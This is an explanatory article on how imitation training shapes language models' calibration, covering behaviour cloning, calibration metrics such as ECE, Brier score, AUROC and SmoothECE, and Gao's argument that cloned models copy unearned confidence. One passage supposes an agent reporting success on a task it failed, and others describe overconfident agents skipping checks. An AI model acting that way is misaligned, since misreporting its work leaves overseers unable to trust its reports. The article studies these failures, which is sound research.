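# Miscalibration in language models trained by imitation, and what it means for their reliability as autonomous agents

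## How language models learn by imitation, and why calibration matters for agents

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build these models mostly by imitation, adjusting the program until its predictions fit what people wrote. They also run the models as autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks, such as repairing software, with little supervision.

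A language model working as an autonomous agent constantly acts on beliefs that may be wrong. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers disagree about whether training by imitation leaves a model well calibrated, and about how later training affects calibration.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a model on recorded demonstrations to predict what the demonstrator did next. It uses supervised learning, which means fitting a model to pairs of inputs and correct outputs.

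Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how ALVINN, a small neural network dating from 1989, learned to steer a converted Chevy van by imitating a human driver. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes. The network received the latest camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and was trained to output the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. Whenever its output differed from the person's steering, the training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to reduce the difference. Afterwards the network could steer alone at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not seen in training.

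This procedure doesn't measure whether the driving is good. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) contrast it with reinforcement learning, where the learner receives a reward, a numerical score for its behaviour. An imitator gets only demonstrations, and the theory doesn't assume that the demonstrator acts optimally.

The human driver kept to the middle of the road, so Pomerleau's recordings never showed how to get back there after a mistake. He had to make 14 shifted and rotated copies of each image, with the steering corrected to match. On one dirt road, the network had learned to steer mainly by a ditch on the right, because the ditch's position was correlated with the correct steering. When the van drove the same road in the other direction, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

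More data doesn't remove the first difficulty. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA trained a much larger network on recordings from about 72 hours of driving. They still had to add artificial off-centre images to keep the car from slowly drifting off the road. They also kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane. Such recordings contain images and steering commands, but not the driver's destination or what the driver had just seen in the mirror.

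### Next-token prediction and the log loss

The same procedure trains a language model, with text in place of the camera image and the next token in place of the steering direction. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, and Foster and colleagues spell out the correspondence. The situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is one new token. The environment then appends that token to the text, and the model acts again.

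The correspondence is exact because the training objective is the same. Write $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ for the tokens of a text and $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that really came at position $t$, given everything before it. The log loss for that token is

$$\ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the real token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training heavily penalizes a model for nearly ruling out the token the writer used.

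The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$L = -\log p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, it gives the sequence a probability of 0.04, the product of the three. The token losses (0.69, 0.22 and 2.30) add up to about 3.22, which is −log 0.04. Developers minimise this sum over trillions of tokens, often after dividing it by the length of the text.

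A model's average log loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often writers use each word. Suppose that, after a certain passage, 70% of writers continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. This is a reason to expect good calibration from imitation, at least about words, but the loss doesn't take into account whether what people wrote is true.

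During training, the model predicts each token from the writer's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from tokens it generated itself, including any mistakes. Researchers have long argued over whether these errors compound.

### Three stages of training

A current model goes through several rounds of training, which differ in where the data come from and in what counts as success.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agentic work, on 23.8 trillion tokens, nearly all of them from web pages, code and scientific text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and any later training is called post-training.

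Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of chosen demonstrations, such as good answers to questions or complete records of a task done well. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls this step "behavioral cloning". Its loss is the sum given above, taken over the tokens of the demonstrated response. The demonstrator in that work is another language model, which is now common. "Imitating human text" is therefore only roughly right for this stage, and any difference in knowledge between demonstrator and imitator may be a difference between two language models.

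For agents, the demonstrations are records of work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from a pipeline that collects such records. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a compact model whose fine-tuning mixture shifted toward agentic data, which supplied 5.7% of the tokens the model had to predict at the start and 68.9% at the end. When a demonstration contained a mistake, the developers left it in the context but didn't train the model to produce it, so that the model would learn how to recover. Pomerleau used a similar remedy for the same problem.

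In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the developers adjust it to make high-reward attempts more likely. The reward may come from a program that runs tests on the model's code, or from a second model that estimates which answer people would prefer. Reflection had Beam make more than 100 million attempts over four weeks.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are forms of imitation, whereas reinforcement learning is not. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but add that imitation still shapes the later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour the model learned by imitation, and developers often penalise the model for moving too far from it.

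Some training methods are hard to classify as either imitation or reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) proposes a method that applies reinforcement learning to ordinary pretraining text. The model reasons about how a text continues, and its reward depends on comparing its prediction with the real next segment. Beam's developers also merged several specialised versions of the model through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from teacher models on text the student has produced. This is a form of imitation, but it doesn't use the usual fixed recordings. It is useful to distinguish training by whether the model learns from a record of what someone else did or from the results of its own attempts.

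Today's deployed agents, including Beam and Nanbeige4.2-3B, have generally been through all three stages. In OpenThoughts-Agent, an 8-billion-parameter model did better on average across seven agentic benchmarks after fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning than after either alone. The makers of the largest commercial models publish less about their methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching the company's reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, and attributes improvements in the model's behaviour to changes in both the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning.

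When a deployed agent has been trained by imitation and then with reward, its behavior alone doesn't show what each stage contributed. If the agent reports success on a task it failed, the cause may be imitation, the later reward, or the combination of the two. Good calibration wouldn't show that imitation is harmless either, since later training may have corrected the miscalibration it caused. Evidence about imitation alone has to come from base models, or from models whose only further training was supervised fine-tuning.

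### Agents and the decisions that depend on confidence

An autonomous agent here is a model run in a loop of action and observation. Ordinary software places a task in the model's context. The model generates text that includes an action, such as a command to run or a page to open. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model generates again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or when its budget of time or tokens runs out.

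Bojarski and colleagues built a simple version of this loop to test their steering network before it went on the road. A simulator showed the network one frame of recorded video, took its steering command, calculated the car's new position, and adjusted the next frame to match. Each command changed what the network saw next, which does not happen when a network learns from a fixed recording. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted this as a human intervention and put the car back.

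The steering network could not ask for that intervention. Its only output was a steering command, however unfamiliar the road looked. A language model has more options, because a question or an admission of ignorance is also text. Take an agent with the job of moving a company's billing program to a new server. At each step it faces choices of this kind:

- whether to answer a question about the old system from what it already has, or to say that it doesn't know;
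- whether to check, for example by opening a file before deleting it or running the tests before reporting that they pass;
- whether to ask the user which of two databases is the live one, or to pick the likelier one and carry on;
- whether to change course after a third failed attempt at the same repair, or to try a fourth;
- when to stop, either because the work is finished or because it is beyond the agent and someone else should take over.

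The right choice in each case depends on how likely the agent is to be right if it goes ahead. An agent can be skilled at a task and still estimate that likelihood poorly. For example, it can be a good programmer but have a poor sense of which of its programs will run.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and her other forecasts match how often it rains just as closely. If it rained on only 50% of the days when she forecast 70%, she would be overconfident about rain, and if it rained on 90% of them, she would be underconfident.

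Good calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Calibration is also relative to the forecaster's information. A colleague with better instruments can give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, and both forecasters can be well calibrated.

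Poor calibration can lead an agent to check its work too little or too much. Suppose an agent is about to delete a configuration file that looks unused. A check that settles the matter takes two minutes, and repairing a wrong deletion takes two hours. If the file is unused with probability $p$, deleting it unchecked loses $(1-p) \times 120$ minutes on average, so the check is worth making whenever $p$ is below about 98.3%. An agent that is right 95% of the time in such cases but acts as if it were right 99% of the time will skip the check, losing six minutes on average to save two. Underconfidence wastes less time in this example. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time but checks anyway spends two minutes to avoid an expected loss of about seven seconds. If such checks interrupt the user often, the user may as well do the work alone.

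A forecaster announces her probability. With a language model it is less obvious where to look, since one could take the probabilities it gives to tokens, a percentage that it states when asked, or the confidence implied by what it does. People on different sides of the dispute over imitation have often looked in different places. They hold three main views:

- Imitation itself causes overconfidence, because the people whose text a model copies knew things that the model does not, and it reproduces their assurance without their knowledge.
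- An imitator misreads its own actions: once it has generated a step that an informed person would take only for a good reason, it goes on as if that step were evidence that the reason exists.
- Imitation yields well-calibrated models, and the training that comes afterwards spoils them.

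## How calibration is measured, from single tokens to whole tasks

To measure calibration, a researcher needs a confidence for each prediction and a judgment of whether the prediction was right. A language model's predictions range from a single token to a finished piece of software, and the kind of confidence depends on the kind of prediction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

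### What the confidence is about

The smallest prediction a language model makes is a single token. The model computes probabilities for the next token every time it runs, so anyone with access to its internals can record them. Its next-token predictions are calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a 70% probability come next about 70% of the time in real text.

A token's probability can serve as a model's confidence in an answer when the whole answer is one token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. Without the letters, a model splits its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and other longer names for the same man, so none of those probabilities is its confidence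 that the answer is Washington.

Multiplying an answer's token probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Researchers sometimes correct for this by taking the $T$-th root of the product for an answer of $T$ tokens. This would change the probability of the three-token sequence in the previous section from 0.04 to about 0.34, but neither number is the chance that an answer is true. Entropy calibration, which compares the randomness of a model's long outputs with its log loss on human text, doesn't measure that chance either.

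Researchers can get closer to the meaning of an answer by sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put the same question to a model many times and let it draw each token at random according to its own probabilities. A second language model then reduces every response to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. The probability of a group $k$ is the total probability of all the wordings $z$ that belong to it:

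$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z \,\in\, k} p(z \mid \text{question}).$$

The share of samples in each group estimates this probability. If 14 of 20 samples mean Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 70%. Semantic calibration means that, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues find that base models are often semantically calibrated.

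Another approach is to ask the model how likely it is to be right, on a scale from 0 to 100. The number it writes is called its verbalised confidence. This method works for almost any task and requires no access to the model's internals.

Kadavath and colleagues devised two further measures. For P(True), the model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". In a variant, the prompt also lists five answers sampled from the model for the same question, so the model can compare them before judging one.

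P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a model's confidence, before it proposes an answer, that it can answer a question correctly. Its target is the fraction of the model's sampled answers that are right. To train a model to predict this fraction, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model and trained it on these labels with the log loss, which is lowest for that question when the model predicts two thirds.

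What a model does is also evidence of its confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing a threshold $t$ into the instructions, so that the model should answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident and should otherwise say that it doesn't know. An examiner can make this the best policy by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

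$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The paper calls it behavioural calibration when a model answers and abstains in line with its real chance of being right. Researchers can test for it by varying the threshold and comparing accuracy and error rates. If a model still gets 30% of its answers wrong at a threshold of 90%, it is acting with too much confidence.

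A model's behaviour can agree with its token probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered four-option questions without the option to abstain, and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded its token probabilities, rescaled them to fit its accuracy, and then allowed it to abstain. The lower its confidence had been, the more often it abstained. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor they tried, including question difficulty.

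An agent's most important prediction is usually whether the whole task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extend P(IK) to P(IS), the probability "that I succeed". They ask for this estimate before a coding agent starts, at three points during its work, and after it has produced a solution. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent write a number from 0 to 100 beside every action. He scores each number against the final outcome rather than the correctness of the action, because long tasks often have many valid routes and it may be unclear which single step was "correct".

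### Scoring the confidences

All the scores below use two values for each of $N$ predictions: $p_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.

A reliability diagram sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin it plots the share of predictions that were right against the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin $B_m$:

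$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share that was right and conf is the average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but it has a simpler description. Pick one right prediction and one wrong prediction at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

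$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

Suppose an agent assigns 80% confidence to 50 tasks and succeeds on 30 of them, and assigns 40% to another 50 and succeeds on 15. Its success rates are 60% and 30%, so the gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.20 and 0.10, and the ECE is their average, 0.15. For the Brier score, the 30 successes at 80% contribute $0.2^2$ each and the 20 failures $0.8^2$ each, for a total of 14. The tasks at 40% add 11, and dividing the sum of 25 by the 100 tasks gives a Brier score of 0.25. For AUROC, the 45 successes and 55 failures form 2,475 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in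 1,050 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,125. Counting each tie as half gives 1,612.5 out of 2,475, or about 0.65.

Now compare a forecaster who knows only that the agent succeeds on 45% of tasks, and says 45% every time.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% (the agent) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 45% every time | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.5 |
| 60% and 30% (the agent, corrected) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.65 |

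The constant forecast has a perfect ECE and a slightly better Brier score than the agent, but it can't help anyone decide which tasks to supervise. The agent's forecasts are too high, but they separate the easier tasks from the harder ones. Replacing 80% with 60% and 40% with 30% would keep that information and remove the calibration error.

The Brier score responds to both qualities. When every prediction in a bin has the same confidence, it splits exactly into two parts:

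$$\text{BS} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains within each bin. The sums are 0.025 and 0.225 for the agent, and 0 and 0.2475 for the constant forecast. The agent loses slightly more through miscalibration than it gains by telling the tasks apart.

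The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster says $c$, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = p$. The log loss has the same property, but not every reasonable-looking score does. With the absolute difference $|c - y|$, a forecaster whose true probability is 60% expects to lose 0.48 by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%. Training an agent on that score would push it towards certainty. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, since the constant forecast gets a perfect ECE while throwing away useful information.

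A low Brier score can be easy to get when success is rare. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Hathidara tested an agent that had not received his calibration training. About 20% of its attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.419 and a Brier score of 0.250 over all steps. Stating 5.7% confidence at every step would have brought the ECE close to zero and the Brier score down to about 0.054, without distinguishing good attempts from bad ones.

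### How bins distort ECE, and SmoothECE

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Suppose an agent says 61% on 50 tasks and succeeds on 40, and says 69% on 50 others and succeeds on 25. If a single bin covers everything from 60% to 70%, the average confidence and the success rate are both 65%, and ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 19 points, and ECE is 0.19. *Calibrate* (2022) shows the reliability diagram of a classifier trained on real breast cancer data changing a great deal when the number of bins goes from 8 to 10.

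Narrow bins cause a different error. They hold few forecasts, which makes calibration look worse than it is. For example, if a perfectly calibrated forecast of 70% sits alone in its bin, the outcome is either 1 or 0, so the gap is 0.3 or 0.7, and on average it is 0.42. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that this overestimate of the error can differ from one model to another, so comparing two models on the same test doesn't necessarily cancel it. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows as the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many test questions justify only twice as many bins. Even with the best number of bins, the error of the estimate shrinks at the same rate, so eight times as many questions only halve it.

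Researchers also disagree about where to put the bin edges. Kadavath and colleagues and Hathidara both use ten bins, but the former put an equal number of predictions in each, while the latter makes the bins equally wide. Their ECE values would therefore not be directly comparable even if their models and tasks were the same.

A tiny change in forecasts can cause a large change in ECE, and this problem would remain even with unlimited data and no bins. An agent that says exactly 50% on every task and succeeds on half of them has an ECE of zero. Suppose it instead says 50.1% on the tasks where it will succeed and 49.9% on the rest. Its success rate is then 100% at the first forecast and 0% at the second, so ECE jumps to about 0.5, although each forecast has moved by only 0.1 percentage points.

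Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with overlapping weighted averages. Each prediction leaves a residual $y_i - p_i$, which is positive for a success and negative for a failure. SmoothECE spreads that residual over nearby confidence levels with a bell-shaped curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, adds up the curves, and measures what is left:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\right| dt.$$

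Residuals of opposite sign cancel when they are close together but mostly don't when they are far apart. A wider curve lets more of them cancel, so the score never rises as the width $\sigma$ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran set $\sigma$ to the one value at which the score equals $\sigma$, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a width.

In the first worked example, SmoothECE is 0.15, the same as ECE, because the agent is overconfident at both levels and no errors cancel. For the agent that says 61% and 69%, SmoothECE is about 0.08 and doesn't depend on where bin edges are drawn. That seems reasonable for a small error, since moving every forecast by four points, to 65%, would make the agent perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE always stays within fixed bounds of the average amount by which the forecasts would have to move to achieve perfect calibration.

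Like ECE, SmoothECE can't detect an uninformative forecast. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that it also rates a constant forecast of the base rate as well calibrated. Ordinary bins are good enough when forecasts take only a few values. In Błasiok and Nakkiran's example, Finnish rain forecasts came in multiples of 10%, so each value could have its own bin. Models that state their confidence in round numbers are a similar case.

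### Tasks with many steps

An agent that states its confidence at every step makes a series of forecasts about one outcome. Hathidara labels every step of an attempt a success or a failure according to how the attempt ended. A high AUROC over these steps could arise because the agent recognizes easy tasks, because it can tell when an attempt is going well, or just because its confidence varies with the number of steps taken.

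Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard task ten times and succeeds once. It always reports a 90% chance of success on the easy task and 10% on the hard one. Its AUROC over all the attempts is 0.90, and its calibration is perfect. But it gives the same number to successful and failed attempts at the same task, so someone watching it work can't tell from that number when an attempt has gone wrong.

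Hathidara therefore calculates AUROC in four ways, which differ in the steps they compare. The last column shows the results over all steps for the untrained ALFWorld agent, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5.

| Measure | Comparison | What can raise it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | easy tasks, position in the attempt, foresight about the attempt | 0.740 |
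| Between-task | the same, with each step's confidence replaced by the average for its task | easy tasks | 0.884 |
| Within-task | successful and failed attempts at the same task | position, foresight | 0.651 |
| Depth-matched within-task | the same, at the same step number | foresight | 0.633 |

The agent was much better at ranking tasks than at ranking attempts at the same task. Ranking tasks helps an operator decide which jobs to give the agent, but deciding whether to interrupt it halfway through a job requires predicting how that attempt will turn out.

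Hathidara tests how much of a score could come from position alone by replacing the stated confidence with minus the step number, so that earlier steps always rank higher. This rule ignores what the agent is doing, yet its pooled AUROC over all steps is 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's stated confidence, because failed attempts tend to run longer and are therefore overrepresented in later steps. Over the first three steps, the rule's AUROC falls to 0.499, about chance, while the agent's is 0.689. A pooled AUROC over whole attempts is therefore weak evidence that an agent can foresee failure, unless it is reported with this comparison or restricted to early steps.

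At the first step, the agent hasn't yet had any feedback on its actions. When Hathidara had the untrained agent always choose its most probable token, the agent's stated confidence at this step was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks he tried. It could rank tasks only after the game had responded.

The stricter measures also need more data. Within-task AUROC can use only tasks on which the agent both succeeded and failed, and over the first three steps only 20 of the 128 tasks met that condition. The agent's AUROC on those tasks was 0.606, with a 95% interval from 0.515 to 0.696. Counting steps instead of tasks would make the sample look much larger than it is, since all the steps of one attempt share a single outcome. Kaddour and colleagues face a similar limit with one forecast per task. On 100 programming tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC before starting work was 0.62, with an interval from 0.50 to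 0.75, which is compatible with either no ability to predict success or a fairly useful one.

### Weaknesses of each way of eliciting confidence

Token probabilities on a multiple-choice question measure how an option compares with the others listed. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which forced the model to judge whether any of the remaining answers was right. Calibration became much worse, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. A model may therefore look well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and still be poor at judging whether a single answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that users usually see only the generated text, not the probabilities. The same is usually true of programs that pass one model's output to another.

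Sampling avoids the problem of wording, but a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it consistently, so its semantic confidence will be high even though the answer is wrong. Precise estimates also need many samples. With 20 samples, an estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points, and for an agent each extra sample may mean carrying out the whole task again. Grouping by meaning works best for short answers. It is much harder to decide whether two different programs, or two plans for moving a database, should count as the same answer.

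P(True) requires a model to judge its own answers, which Kadavath and colleagues found was harder for their models than judging samples from smaller models. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so P(True) partly measures whether the model has learned how to use the scale.

How well P(IK) works depends on what its training covered. On trivia questions like those in training, it separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.864. On Lambada, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, it scored only 0.606 and gave uniformly low probabilities. A high P(IK) also doesn't always indicate knowledge. If asked for a composite number (one with factors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time,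 an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

Verbalised confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but perhaps also the one most easily changed by the wording of a prompt. Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so they barely distinguished one task from another. Telling a model to look for bugs in a finished solution, instead of checking that it was correct, lowered the average estimate by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by nearly the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the instruction improved calibration without making the model better at spotting failures. A stated number also depends on how well a model puts its uncertainty into words, which may differ from how well it tracks that uncertainty internally.

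A decision to answer or abstain carries less information about a model's confidence than a stated probability. Suppose a model is told to answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, and 80% of its answers are right. It appears to comply. But half of those answers might have had a 98% chance of being right and half only 62%, in which case it should have withheld the second half. Decisions also depend on the consequences of each option. An agent about to delete a configuration file should check first whether it is 50% or 95% confident, so an observer who sees it check learns little about its confidence. An agent that rarely asks for help may be overconfident, or its instructions may have discouraged questions.

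Grading errors affect all of these methods. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that exact-match grading, which checks an answer against a list of accepted wordings, can mark a valid answer wrong because it is worded differently. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but the grader rejects one in ten of its right answers. Its measured accuracy is then 81%, and it looks overconfident by nine points solely because of the grading.

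## The view that imitation copies confidence the model has not earned

People ask, check and hedge as often as their own knowledge warrants. A model trained by behaviour cloning copies how often they do so, although its knowledge is different. The AI researcher Leo Gao pointed out in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) that the model will therefore be overconfident when the demonstrator has more knowledge than it does, and underconfident when the demonstrator has less.

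### Guessing a fact and then acting on it

Suppose a company trains a model on records of its clerks paying invoices. Each invoice must go through one of four accounts, and each account is right for a quarter of the invoices. In 90% of the records, the clerk knows the right account from a meeting or long experience and pays without comment. In the other 10%, the clerk doesn't know and asks a colleague. The records contain no other clue to which account is right or whether the clerk knew.

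Let $x$ be the clerk's next step and $h$ the hidden fact behind it. Here $h$ has five possible values: the clerk knows that the answer is account 1, 2, 3 or 4 (22.5% each), or the clerk doesn't know (10%). The probability of any step is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h),$$

which comes to 10% for asking and 22.5% for paying from each account. A well-trained clone (the model that behaviour cloning produces) will learn exactly these numbers, since they minimise the log loss.

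Gao's central point is that a step can be drawn from this distribution in two ways. One is to draw $x$ directly from $P(x)$. The other is to draw $h$ from $P(h)$ and then $x$ from $P(x \mid h)$, the distribution of a clerk's steps when that value of $h$ is true. Any given step is equally likely under both methods. The clone therefore behaves like someone who guesses at random what the clerk knew and then acts as if the guess were an observation. This describes the clone's output, and the network may not compute any such guess internally.

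Over 1,000 invoices, the clerks ask 100 times and pay 900 times from the right account. The clone also asks 100 times. It pays correctly 225 times and wrongly 675 times, so its payments are right 25% of the time. Each one looks like the payment of a clerk who knew, because the records contain no hesitant payments to copy. (A related view, that the clone then takes its own payment as evidence about the right account, concerns what happens afterwards.)

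More training wouldn't help, because the clone already has the best log loss available to a model that can't see the fact. Its average loss is about 1.57 per step. A more prudent model that asks 90% of the time and gives each account 2.5% has a loss of about 3.33, and one that always asks has an infinite loss, since it gives zero probability to what most clerks did. If the model could see which account was right, the loss would fall to about 0.33. The difference, about 1.25, is $0.9 \times \log 4$, the extra loss from not knowing which of four accounts to use in the 90% of cases where the clerk knew. Always choosing the most probable step makes matters worse, because asking is less probable than any of the accounts, so the clone would never ask.

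The clone is perfectly calibrated at next-token prediction, because it gives each account a probability of 22.5% and each account comes next in 22.5% of real records. Gao's criticism is about behavioural calibration. The clone asks in 10% of cases, although 75% of the payments it makes would be wrong, and asking more often would not reduce its loss.

### Other gaps between demonstrator and model

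The model may also know more than the people it copies. If the clerks ask which account to use 10% of the time, and nothing shows which of them are ignorant, the clone will also ask 10% of the time, even if it could tell the account from the invoice. Gao adds that such a model may gather information it doesn't need and then ignore it, and so decide as poorly as the human. He considers this less dangerous than overconfidence, though it wastes resources and can lead people to underestimate what the model knows. The same model could be overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others.

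The argument also applies when the person and the model have the same information. Gao imagines that both have a calculator that costs a little to use. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses it. A model that copies this person but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too seldom, and a model that is better will use it too often. The same formula applies if $h$ is the result of the sum, which the person has worked out, while the model has only a spread of plausible answers.

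This extension matters for agents because more context can give the model information it lacks, but not skill it lacks. Even for information, Gao thought it impractical to write down everything a demonstrator knows, since so much of it is implicit. He also thought that if the developers left out one relevant fact, the model would give no sign that anything was missing and would go on as if it had the fact.

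Gao expected miscalibration to persist in superhuman models trained by imitation, because greater ability doesn't change what the training objective rewards. He seems right about private facts, since even a very capable model can't infer from an invoice what someone said in a meeting last week. But in general knowledge and arithmetic, models should catch up with and then overtake the people they imitate, so his argument implies that they will do more needless checking there and be less overconfident. He hoped that reinforcement learning could restore calibration.

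His evidence in 2021 was that GPT-2 and GPT-3 hallucinated, meaning they produced fluent but false statements. That fits the argument, but a model can also produce false statements for reasons unrelated to what its demonstrators knew.

### The imitation gap

A year earlier, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) had proved the same result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* for agents that learn to navigate and play simple games. Developers often train such an agent to copy a teacher program that can see the whole map, while the agent sees only what is near it. Weihs and colleagues call the teacher's extra knowledge privileged information. They prove that the best imitator's probabilities in a given situation are the average of the teacher's probabilities over all the true states that look the same to the imitator. They call the resulting difference between teacher and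 imitator the imitation gap. The average is the same as Gao's sum, with the map as the hidden fact.

In one of their examples, an agent faces several doors. The first opens only with a code and always gives a reward of 1. One of the others, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and the rest each hide a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door hides the reward of 2 and opens it at once. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher picks at random among the three unlocked doors and averages $-2/3$ per attempt, while a student that ignored the teacher and learned the code would earn 1.

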